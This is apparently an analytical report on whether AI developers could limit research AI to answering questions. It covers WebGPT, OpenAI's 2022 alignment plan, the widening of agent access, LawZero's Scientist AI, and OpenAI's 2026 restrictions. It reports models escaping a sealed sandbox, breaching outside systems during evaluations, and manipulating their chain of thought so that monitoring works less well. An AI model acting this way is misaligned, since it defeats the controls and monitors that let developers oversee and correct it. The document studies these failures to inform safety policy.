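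The argument also justifies only some of the companies' use of agents. If agents are valuable because they can do safety research and find security flaws, a company could give them to its safety and security teams without using them to make models more capable. Pachocki answers that safety and capability work are hard to separate because progress on safety has usually come with general progress. Training models on human feedback made the first AI assistants possible, and researchers could monitor a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, only after they had built models that reason in writing. Capability research has helped safety in the past, but safety work may not keep up when agents speed up both, and OpenAI says it can't assume that it will.

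People would also have to check the safety research that agents produce, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI's evaluations show one of the main tools for watching agents, chain-of-thought monitoring, becoming less reliable. Models are learning to manipulate their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

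Another justification is that limited use reveals problems before many people encounter them. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's safety mission guides its strategy, and according to the magazine, the company gives new capabilities to technical users through Claude Code before offering them more widely. Employees are an even smaller and more expert group, so testing with them first seems to follow the same principle.

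Stix and colleagues see the same practice as a danger, because a company that learns what its model can do by letting staff use it may discover harmful abilities only after something has gone wrong. They also argue that companies have less incentive to make internal models safe. Customers may abandon an unreliable product, but they never see the internal model, and safeguards often make a model less useful to staff. Testing on staff limits the number of people affected, but staff have access to training clusters and unreleased models, so a mistake by an employee's agent can do damage that a customer's agent could not.

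### A proposal to hold back the leader

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, suggested a different way to slow recursive self-improvement in a thread that Willison quoted. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier then could not advance, by definition, and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for its own research while trying to hinder others. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself and would rather open it up to as many people as possible, but he thinks that if the company with the best model calls for a slowdown, it should begin with itself.

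The proposal restricts the leader's researchers more than an oracle would, because they could not even ask their best model a question about frontier research. But every other company could run the same model as an agent with any permissions it liked, so the proposal restricts those companies less than an oracle would.

The rule would do more to spread power than to stop progress. A company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rule would then bind that company, and a third could overtake it in the same way. The old leader could also continue its research with people and weaker models. Progress might slow if the leader was so far ahead that the others needed time to catch up, but not if several companies were close together, as Patel and Amodei agreed they had been.

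Under Howard's rule, the leader would also have to accept the worst outcome in the game, restricting while its rivals deploy. Anthropic has said that it would slow down only if others did too, so it would probably not agree unless forced to. The accusation of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because the hidden limits Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5 exempted its own researchers, who were best placed to speed up AI development.

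## Whether limits to question answering were ever a real option

In the game between two rival companies, each could choose to restrict its AI to answering questions. Whether any company really had that choice depends on what counts as an option. The restriction was technically possible if a company could run a useful assistant that only answered questions. A developer seriously considered it if people with the authority to decide compared it with the alternatives. It was stable under competition if a company could keep to it while its rivals did not. Whether the restriction met these conditions changed between 2020 and 2025, as models became more capable.

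### When models only returned text

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took in text and returned text. It could not open a web page or run a program, so people had to act on its answers themselves. OpenAI's first Codex model, from 2021, suggested code and left the programmer to run it. OpenAI later retired that model and reused the name for a suite of products that includes today's agent, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*.

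Early models were limited to answering questions by default, because acting on a model's text requires separate software. A developer that wanted this limit only had to leave that software out. The early models are therefore poor evidence that anyone chose the limit for safety.

OpenAI built such software for a research model called WebGPT, which it presented in December 2021. The paper *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al.) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, and replied with one command, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. A program carried out the command and returned a new summary. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote an answer with references.

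WebGPT answered questions, but it worked in the same kind of loop as an agent. GPT-3 needed further training to do this, because its original training hadn't covered the commands the browser accepted. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

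OpenAI said it gave GPT-3 a browser to make its answers more accurate. The model tended to make up facts when a task required obscure knowledge, and with a browser it could look facts up and cite its sources. OpenAI was trying to build a better question-answering system, and a strict text-only rule would have made that system less accurate.

WebGPT could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues explained that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model ever happened to do it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low, but for more capable models they wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even during training.

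The limit relied on the assumption that following a link changes nothing. Web standards require this, but on many real sites a link can log a user out or delete a file. WebGPT couldn't log in anywhere without forms, so most such links were probably harmless to it. The limit also did nothing about problems with the answers. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative than they deserved, and that training rewarded the model for choosing references that would convince its human judges. Both problems weaken the human review that an oracle-restricted design depends on.

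About six months before OpenAI published WebGPT, Facebook's AI researchers published a conversational system that used a search engine. Its access to the web was narrower because it wrote a query and received a set of documents, while WebGPT could start new searches and choose which links to follow.

### An OpenAI researcher weighs the cost of restriction

The closest thing to a published decision about restricting access is a proposal by Jacob Hilton, one of the leaders of the WebGPT project. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022), he proposed that researchers spend the next few years building a truthful text-only assistant. It would do any reasonable task that it could perform through text-based interfaces and that required no side effects in the real world. In ordinary use, 99.9% of its unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that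 were too likely to be false and that the system could have recognised as such.

This assistant would have been close to the read-only level of permissions, so at least one OpenAI researcher was aiming for a largely restricted system. But Hilton also required it to compete with the best systems of its time, and he chose the design as practice for aligning more powerful AI, not as a rule for how OpenAI's staff should use AI.

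Hilton then considered the objection that research like WebGPT would let AI "out of the box" by encouraging models to interact with the outside world. He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that models need less access to cause harm as they improve, so only heavy restrictions would make them meaningfully safer. He found restrictions that heavy hard to justify because they would greatly hinder research. He added that early access would expose problems while the stakes were low and give organisations practice in assessing them.

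The argument about the drawbacks of confinement is incomplete. A more capable model needs less access to do damage, but it can also do more damage, so both the drawbacks and the benefits of confining it grow. Hilton's conclusion requires the drawbacks to grow faster. It also depends on moderate restrictions being nearly useless, which a critic disputed later in 2022. The critic argued that even a moderate limit makes it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works and how to manipulate people. The critic also thought that a company in OpenAI's position should accept the drawbacks of confinement and set an example.

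The incidents of summer 2026 support parts of both positions. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability, which shows that a capable model can defeat a serious attempt at confinement. But OpenAI restored its container service with extra restrictions, and Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its clusters by default. Both companies evidently think partial limits are worth having even if they hinder research somewhat.

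A researcher who had discussed the risks with the WebGPT team defended the project on different grounds, arguing that a company can get the same amount of useful work from a less intelligent model with more access or a more intelligent model with less. The researcher believed that most of the catastrophic risk came from intelligence, especially from models that pursue goals in ways people don't understand or that only pretend to share their developers' aims. On this view, confining a model would add more risk than it removed if the company had to make the model smarter to compensate. The researcher also considered web access a minor danger compared with the access an AI would need to help improve other AI systems.

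The critic replied that intelligence is not a single quantity. A developer might build a system that excels at its task but has little information about the wider world, and keeping it off the internet would help keep it that way. This is harder with a language model trained on much of the internet, although such a model would still have little information about current events or the company's own systems.

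In practice, frontier developers have trained the most capable models they could and also given them more access, rather than limiting one to allow more of the other. The defence of WebGPT is an argument for giving a weaker model more freedom, and it offers much less support for doing the same with a company's strongest model.

Hilton described training models on tasks that require real-world side effects as a "bright line", and thought developers should consider carefully before crossing it.

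### The August 2022 plan

On 24 August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's strategy in *Our approach to alignment research*. They didn't expect to find one method that would keep AI aligned however capable it became. They wanted to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, then have it help align its successors. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work.

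Leike and his co-authors gave several reasons for using language models in alignment research. The models had already absorbed a lot of knowledge about human values from the internet. "Out of the box", they were not independent agents and did not pursue their own goals in the world. They also did not need unrestricted internet access, since many alignment research tasks could be phrased as language or coding problems.

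This wording stops short of a commitment to assistants that only answer questions. "Out of the box" describes a model before anyone adds tools or trains it further. A model that doesn't need unrestricted internet access may still have restricted access, and Leike and his co-authors named future versions of WebGPT, which already browsed the web, as a possible foundation for research assistants. They also expected AI systems eventually to "conceive, implement, study, and develop" better alignment techniques. Implementing and studying a technique normally means running code, though they did not specify whether people or the AI would run it.

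The plan's remark about the internet also does not cover other kinds of access. A model with no internet connection can still have wide permissions on a training cluster, while a model that browses the web may only answer questions. The remark therefore does not settle most of what matters for research agents inside a company.

The plan did explain how people might keep up with an AI's output. OpenAI believed evaluating alignment research was substantially easier than producing it, especially with help from AI. In one of its experiments, people checking summaries found 50% more flaws on average when a model gave them critical comments, even when other people had written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. This is encouraging for a design that leaves judgement to people, although a summary is much easier to check than a new research result.

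OpenAI listed several weaknesses of its plan. AI help with evaluation could amplify small biases in the assistant. The least capable models that could contribute to alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case they would be little help in solving the problem. In August 2022, the models were also not yet capable enough to serve as research assistants.

### The replies

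Readers disagreed about whether the plan involved confinement. One took it as a proposal to train AI systems that were not agents and limit their influence on the world, for example by keeping them off the internet. Another thought the limits might be temporary, applying mainly during training to help produce a system that people could trust with more access later.

According to a longer critique, OpenAI's other teams could use the assistant to build more capable models, since an AI that helps with alignment research will probably help with AI research in general. Leike had acknowledged in March 2022 that a system very similar to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because the daily work of the two fields is much the same. But he expected machine learning research to become automated anyway once models were capable enough, so he thought his project might not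 change the overall pace.

The critic found this answer strange, because the tool might still do more harm than good. That concern was justified in practice, since OpenAI's whole research organisation now uses Codex and the company has no published rule reserving its research agents for safety work. Leike was also right that automation would arrive, but OpenAI helped bring it about, so its arrival doesn't show that the company's choices made no difference.

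The same critic questioned whether people could judge the AI's work, because experts disagreed about which existing alignment research was useful and so would have no agreed standard for research written by an AI. Yet the critic thought that a system that could write many alignment plans and do nothing else would be a huge step forward if some of the plans were good. The critic also thought it would probably be good for safety overall, unless it was intelligent enough to persuade people to release it. Such a system would be an oracle, and writers on oracles had raised much the same concern about manipulation years earlier.

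In another exchange, a commenter asked for a technical argument that training InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, carried less than a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. A researcher replied that avoiding risks that small would rule out promising research for almost no benefit, though the researcher wanted much more caution with powerful systems. By the strictest standard, even an ordinary chatbot trained on human feedback had never been confined, because GPT-3 was already exchanging text with the contractors who rated its answers.

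### How access widened

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only return text. The table lists the main steps from returning text to taking actions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and published research.

| Date | Step | New access | Limit the developer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT, a research model from OpenAI | Searching the web and following links | No forms |
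| March 2023 | Plugins for ChatGPT | Browsing, running Python code and using outside services | Code ran in a sandbox, and few users had access at first |
| October 2024 | Computer use for Anthropic's Claude | Operating a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | Test release for developers |
| February 2025 | Research preview of Claude Code | Editing files and running commands from a programmer's terminal | Permission prompts |
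| 16 May 2025 | Codex agent from OpenAI | Editing files and running tests in the cloud | No internet access during a task |
| 3 June 2025 | Codex update | Internet access during a task | Off by default |

The developers' reasons were mostly practical. OpenAI wanted plugins to give ChatGPT current information, reliable calculations and access to other companies' services. Anthropic presented computer use as a way for Claude to work with ordinary software, so that developers would not have to build a special tool for each task. The company also argued that an early release would let it deal with safety problems before the stakes became too high, much as Hilton had argued about web access. It offered Claude Code to programmers as a way to delegate substantial engineering work.

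Codex is the best-documented case of a developer starting with a strict limit and then relaxing it. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) described an agent that could edit files and run tests on its own, usually for between one and thirty minutes. Each task had its own isolated container. OpenAI's *Codex system card* explains that the company first set up the container with the user's code and tools, then switched off internet access before the agent began work and kept it off during the task.

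OpenAI allowed Codex internet access on 3 June, 18 days after launch. Codex could then install and upgrade the software packages a project depends on and run tests that need outside resources, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users had to turn on access for each environment and could control which domains Codex reached.

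OpenAI could not have learned much about the dangers of an offline agent in eighteen days, and it may have planned the change before the launch. The limit also had a narrower purpose than the older proposals for oracles, which mainly addressed the AI's own goals. *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, a commentary on the launch, interpreted it as a defence against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file that it reads. Cutting off the internet keeps out many such instructions and makes it harder for an agent that follows one to send data out.

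OpenAI could in principle have limited its researchers to question answering, because the Codex interface had separate buttons for questions about a codebase ("Ask") and tasks that change it ("Code"). But even "Ask" was not strictly text-only. OpenAI's instructions allowed the model to run commands to check an answer, for example to count lines of code, and by 2025 a good answer to a question about code often involved doing so.

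OpenAI said openly that it expected developers to keep the work they wanted to do themselves and delegate the rest to agents, and that running several agents at once would become the normal way to produce good code. Its own engineers already used Codex for repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming and writing tests. OpenAI still considered it essential for people to review all the agent's code before using it.

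These are public release dates, and staff often had access earlier. For example, Claude Code was an internal tool at Anthropic before its preview. The limits in the table applied to customers, and the companies haven't published a comparable history of what their own researchers' systems could access.

### What developers have written about their own staff

No known public document shows that a frontier developer considered limiting its own research staff to question-answering assistants and rejected the idea. Hilton wrote about what access models had while researchers were studying them. The 2022 plan described future assistants but did not compare a restricted version with an agent, and the Codex announcement explained the limits of a product. None of them records a decision about how a company's researchers should use AI in general.

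Developers may have discussed the question despite the missing document, because companies rarely publish their internal debates. Some discussion of related risks certainly took place. The researcher who defended WebGPT recalled that people on the project wondered early on whether its web access was a significant danger. The researcher told them the case for danger was very weak, and believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if the arguments against it had been stronger.

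Two participants in the same 2022 debate gave conflicting accounts of opinion inside the companies. One could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who seemed interested in extensive confinement, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind who thought about it. The other, the critic of WebGPT, had the impression from conversations at all three companies that they were counting on something like it. Both accounts are personal impressions, and their disagreement was partly about what confinement meant.

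OpenAI has also described restriction as something it might use later. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says that if a model's risks became unacceptable relative to its benefits, it might release the model only in constrained environments or to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

The last of these would separate the AI from the public but not from OpenAI's staff. If a model is to develop technologies for release, someone inside the company has to run it, perhaps as a research agent with wide permissions. Outsiders would receive only its finished work, as with an oracle, while the company's researchers could use it without that limit. Such a policy could make internal deployment more important when the company considered a model too dangerous to release.

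The same document helps explain why OpenAI did not restrict its systems by default. The company once expected a sudden jump to world-changing AI, which would justify unusual caution with much weaker systems, and in 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and believes that the way to make each one safe is to learn from using the one before. On this view, a developer learns little about the risks of an assistant that can act by studying one that cannot. The reasoning is sensible as long as the failures are small enough to learn from, but it gives a company little guidance on when to stop.

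### Abandoned without debate, or never stable

Developers may have given up the restriction without deciding to. Each step had a modest justification, such as fewer invented facts or an easier way to install packages, and each added only a little risk beyond that of the previous systems. A company that judges every step separately can go from a question-answering assistant to an agent on its cluster without comparing the two. Nakano and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to rise with capability, which would have required such a comparison, but they did not specify what would count as proof or who would judge it.

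"Without debate" is too strong for the period as a whole, because people, including OpenAI's researchers, argued publicly about web access in 2022. It fits internal use better, because the public arguments were about training models on the internet and releasing them, and much less about whether a company's own researchers should let AI run their experiments.

The other reading is that the restriction was never stable, because text-only models were an early stage of the technology. METR measures models by the length of task they can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. According to figures Anthropic cites, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours a year after that. Letting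 a model act alone gains little if a person has to step in after four minutes. Once it can work for hours, the person relaying its commands becomes the main source of delay.

The timing fits this reading, since Claude Code and the Codex agent both appeared in the first half of 2025, when models could first complete tasks of an hour or more. But the early restriction ended partly because companies invested in ending it. OpenAI had to teach GPT-3 to use a browser, and it trained the model behind the Codex agent by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where the model learned to rerun tests until they passed. Agents would have improved more slowly if developers had put the same effort into models that only gave advice.

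A company could still have limited its own researchers to question-answering assistants after agents became available. The main obstacle was competition. Outside developers could buy Claude Code and Codex from 2025, so a frontier developer that imposed this limit would have denied its staff tools that its customers and rivals had. The limit might have lasted while the overall speedup from agents was small. An agreement among all the leading developers might have lasted longer, but none was ever in place, so it is unknown how stable one would have been.

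Technical possibility is the easiest of the three meanings of "option" to establish. Companies could always have left out the tools, and in 2025 OpenAI was selling a question-answering mode alongside its agent. There is some evidence that developers seriously considered restricting models in research, but no public evidence that they considered it for their own staff. Stability is the most doubtful of the three, at least for a company acting alone.

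The best time for an agreement was probably around 2022, when models were so weak that companies would have given up little by limiting them to question answering. The agreement would also have prevented little harm then, so its value would have depended on companies keeping to it in 2025 and 2026, when agents had become useful and every participant had more to gain by leaving.

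## What restricting research agents would cost

If a frontier developer limited its AI to answering questions today, its researchers would lose agents they already use. The loss would vary greatly by task. Some tasks need many attempts on a real system, and without an agent, a person would have to carry out each one. For other tasks, people have to check the result anyway, so an agent saves them much less work.

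### Tasks where an answer is enough

A mathematical proof has no effect until someone uses it, and a reader can check it without knowing how the author found it. If the proof is in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can do most of this work by verifying each step mechanically. An agent's proof takes as long to check as a restricted assistant's. But a formal proof usually fails in the checker many times before it passes, and under a strict text-only rule a person would have to run the checker each time. A company could avoid this by letting the model run only the checker, in a sealed container.

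Code review also produces text that people can check. An engineer can usually tell whether a comment on a proposed change is right by looking at the line in question. Anthropic's automated reviewer could read changes and comment on them without permission to modify anything. But some bugs appear only when the code runs, and a reviewer that can't run tests can flag these but not confirm them.

Critiquing experimental designs may be the best use of a restricted assistant, because it happens before the company has used any computing power on the experiment. The assistant might notice that a comparison has no control group or that the test data overlap with the training data. Considering twenty criticisms for five minutes each takes a researcher less than two hours, which is worthwhile if one of them prevents a flawed three-day run.

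In February 2026, for example, a model found a simple form for a complicated formula in theoretical physics. According to Anthropic (2026), people identified the problem and the model did the simplifying and generalising. A physicist can test such a result by putting numbers into both versions of the formula. Anthropic left open how far this approach would extend to problems with less algebraic structure.

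Even laboratory research partly consists of reading and writing. Albert, an AI scientist described by the British research funding agency ARIA (2026), divides its work among several roles. An Explorer uses lab tools directly to make the first observations. A Theorist reads the results so far and proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, and a Director chooses which hypothesis to test next. A rule that allowed AI only to answer questions would take away the Explorer's tools but barely affect the Theorist and the Director.

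### A proof from a model built to work alone

The most prominent test of how much an answer alone can achieve came from geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

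pairs, where C is a constant. The added term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs rises only a little faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which few people had expected to bear on the problem.

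People did much of the work around the proof. OpenAI chose the problem by trying the model on a collection of Erdős's questions. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the result had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". The model didn't need permission to change anything, so a strict oracle could have written the same proof.

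But OpenAI designed the model to work autonomously for very long periods, which made it far from an ordinary question-answering assistant, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model can reason for days without access to files or a network, so a company that restricted permissions could keep this ability in mathematics, as long as it did not also limit how long the model could think.

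Developers might lose more from a restriction on training. They often teach models to persist by giving them long tasks in which they run code and try again when it fails. If the geometry model became persistent partly through such training, a company that never let its models act would have ended up with a model that was worse at mathematics. OpenAI says that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or build software around it to search through proof strategies. This makes it more likely that the ability came from general training, but does not show how much of that training involved acting.

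Checking also takes more work when most answers are wrong. If only one in ten of a model's proofs is correct, mathematicians have to examine ten on average to find a correct one. Agents have the same problem, but an agent that can run a proof checker may discard the incorrect proofs itself.

### Tasks that need many trials

The OpenAI model behind the geometry proof also worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Nobody can solve this problem by reading. In an internal evaluation, the model devised a new schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) towards the end of training. OpenAI reports that this led to a significant improvement.

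The schedule was easy to use once the model had found it. After it became public, six more record-setting entries cited it, and the number of steps fell from 3,030 in the first to 2,890 in the last. A restricted assistant could have suggested the same schedule, but someone would have had to train a model to test it, and train another to test each variation.

Faults on a live cluster are harder still to fix with a question-answering assistant. When training jobs crashed across Anthropic's cluster, an assistant with access to the logs might have narrowed down the possible causes, but an engineer would have had to test each one. Anthropic estimated that the work would have taken two to three days without Claude. An engineer with good advice from an assistant would probably have needed no longer than that.

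The estimates in the table are rough judgements, because no known trial has tested the same model on all of the listed tasks with and without permission to act.

| Task | What people would have to do under an answers-only rule | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | Read it or run a proof checker | Small |
| Reviewing code | Compare each comment with the code | Small |
| Criticising an experimental design | Judge each criticism | Small |
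| Running one experiment that takes a week | Start it and report the result | Small |
| Watching a training run | Keep supplying logs, unless the assistant can read them itself | Small with read access, large without |
| Tuning a small model over hundreds of short runs | Start every run and report every result | Large |
| Finding a fault on a live cluster | Change each setting and report what happens | Large |

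A company could avoid much of the loss by choosing a looser rule. Assistants could watch training runs and tune small models much as agents do now if they were allowed to read logs and run code in sealed containers while people made every change to live systems. Faults that appear only on the full cluster would still take longer to fix. The containers would also have to be secure, and one of OpenAI's has already failed.

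### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, leads the main effort to design a research AI that is not an agent. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

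Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train an oracle that is very unlikely to develop goals, whereas older proposals mostly tried to confine an AI that might already have dangerous ones. The paper attributes AI goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human writing, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation, and they earn rewards for answers that people like, which may teach them to influence people.

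Scientist AI separates facts from claims before training begins, to prevent imitation. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go into the dataset as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something. If three websites say that a drug works, the dataset contains three claims but doesn't establish whether it does. The Predictor has to estimate how likely the drug is to work by considering what would best explain the three claims, which may be that all three sites copied the same press release.

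The ideal answer is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior belief and updating it on all the evidence. If P₀ is the prior and D is the dataset, the Predictor tries to approximate

P₀(statement | context, D)

For a difficult question, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these too, and the system averages over several explanations to reach its answer.

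A rule called consequence invariance forbids rewarding the Predictor during training for what happens after someone uses its answers. The rule is meant to keep the Predictor from learning to influence people. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make sure of it. The Predictor can't improve its score this way because its training data are fixed in advance. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

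Ordinary software around the Predictor then decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor for the probability of some specified harm if the answer goes out, *p*, and if it does not, *q*. It withholds the answer if

log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 30%. With natural logarithms the left side is about 3.7, so any threshold below that blocks the answer.

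### What the safety proof depends on

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with this filter in place. They group all possible Predictors by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share at any level. After training, the dangerous share at every level is at most C × R, so the overall chance of producing a dangerous Predictor is also at most C × R.

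If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper limit would be 1, which is true of any probability. The proof is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that R and C are both small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of making all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

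They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for a neural network, because a single fault in how it represents emotional dependence could cause thousands of errors at once. So whether coordinated errors are rare depends on how networks generalise, and counting the errors can't determine that.

Nobody can calculate R or C for a realistic system. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. They set requirements for separating facts from claims but don't supply a finished method, and they accept that the Predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words. The paper does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the Predictor.

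### Would Scientist AI replace research agents?

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents Scientist AI as a way to speed up research by generating hypotheses and estimating probabilities. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, where accuracy means agreement with the existing evidence. But when that evidence doesn't settle whether a new training method will work, an honest Predictor has to report its uncertainty, and someone still has to run the experiment.

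The design allows separate code, which people can audit, to search or use tools when the system needs to, while the Predictor estimates the risks of those actions. Such a research system could run experiments as an agent does, so it would avoid many of the drawbacks of an answers-only rule. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he believed the Predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The paper published that July leaves the safety case for such agents to future work.

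Developers would also have to give up some training methods. Consequence invariance rules out reinforcement learning that gives a model preferences about future states of the world. Today's coding agents gained much of their skill from being rewarded for getting programs to pass tests. A company could perhaps recover that skill another way, but LawZero has not yet shown that a Predictor with auditable software around it would match today's coding agents.

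LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). It had not decided what its eventual product would be, but it was first aiming to build a tool that attaches to existing models and blocks harmful behaviour. Its executive director was seeking government money, partly for computing power.

LawZero's *Research* lists experiments as well as theory, but the experiments used existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and did not test whether a Scientist AI would work. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models often answered perfectly. This matters for safety because a model that can detect such disturbances might be able to tell when it is in training.

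Critics cited by Wiblin doubt that the approach would be technically sound in practice. They also think it may come too late, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio strengthens the second objection when he says, in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, that an AI guarding agents must be at least as smart as they are. He hopes to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale.

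Bengio answers that it is absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. That is a good reason for companies to wait for something safer, but it does not make them more likely to wait. If LawZero's tool for blocking harmful actions succeeds first, companies may use it to supervise their research agents rather than to replace them.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

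In July 2026, OpenAI models breached outside systems, including Hugging Face's, during internal evaluations. Separately, the long-running model that produced the geometry proof had behaved in unwanted ways. OpenAI had paused internal access to it and later restored limited access.

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI came close to limiting models on its research clusters to answering questions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused all frontier model runs there that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case which other work could resume. OpenAI has not published any measurement of how much research it lost in the meantime.

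The restrictions on training lasted longer. After OpenAI shut down its training container service on 20 July and restored it with tighter limits, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. This period included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns, and that other research and product work continued.

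*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It gives no total cost but refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the breach alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

The new monitoring is a continuing expense that OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely. If the same rate applied to a researcher who used $600 of inference a day, monitoring would cost $120 a day, less than the $150 that safety researchers earned per hour in one of the experiments with agents. That would be much cheaper than paying someone to carry out the agent's suggestions, but it gives weaker protection because the agent can still take a dangerous action if the monitoring fails to recognise it.

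OpenAI also trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably. In tests based on the July breach, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but such tests can miss a lot. The long-running model's unwanted behaviour had not appeared in OpenAI's evaluations before staff began using it.

### Where the computing power went

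OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August and paused internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that other models were using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra-class models before the new restrictions, since (0.85 × 0.592)/0.172 ≈ 2.9. If the total before the restrictions is 100, the figures are roughly as follows.

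| Models | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25 | 10 |
| Others | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The strict new limit on OpenAI's most capable models reduced the total by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks this is because researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, which matches what staff told it. It concludes that computing power stays valuable under new controls and that researchers will find other uses for it.

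A company can keep a dangerous model in secure environments without leaving its processors idle. It can also choose what to restore first, as OpenAI did when it gave priority to safety and alignment work. But if the purpose is to slow AI research as a whole, restricting one class of models may achieve little, because most of the computing power goes to work on other models.

The figures also don't show that the restrictions did little to hinder research. An experiment on a weaker model may be less useful than the one it replaced. The July restrictions had already lowered the baseline for the comparison. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in Astra-class experiments went to runs intended to test the safety and security improvements, so part of the later fall may be due to those tests ending.

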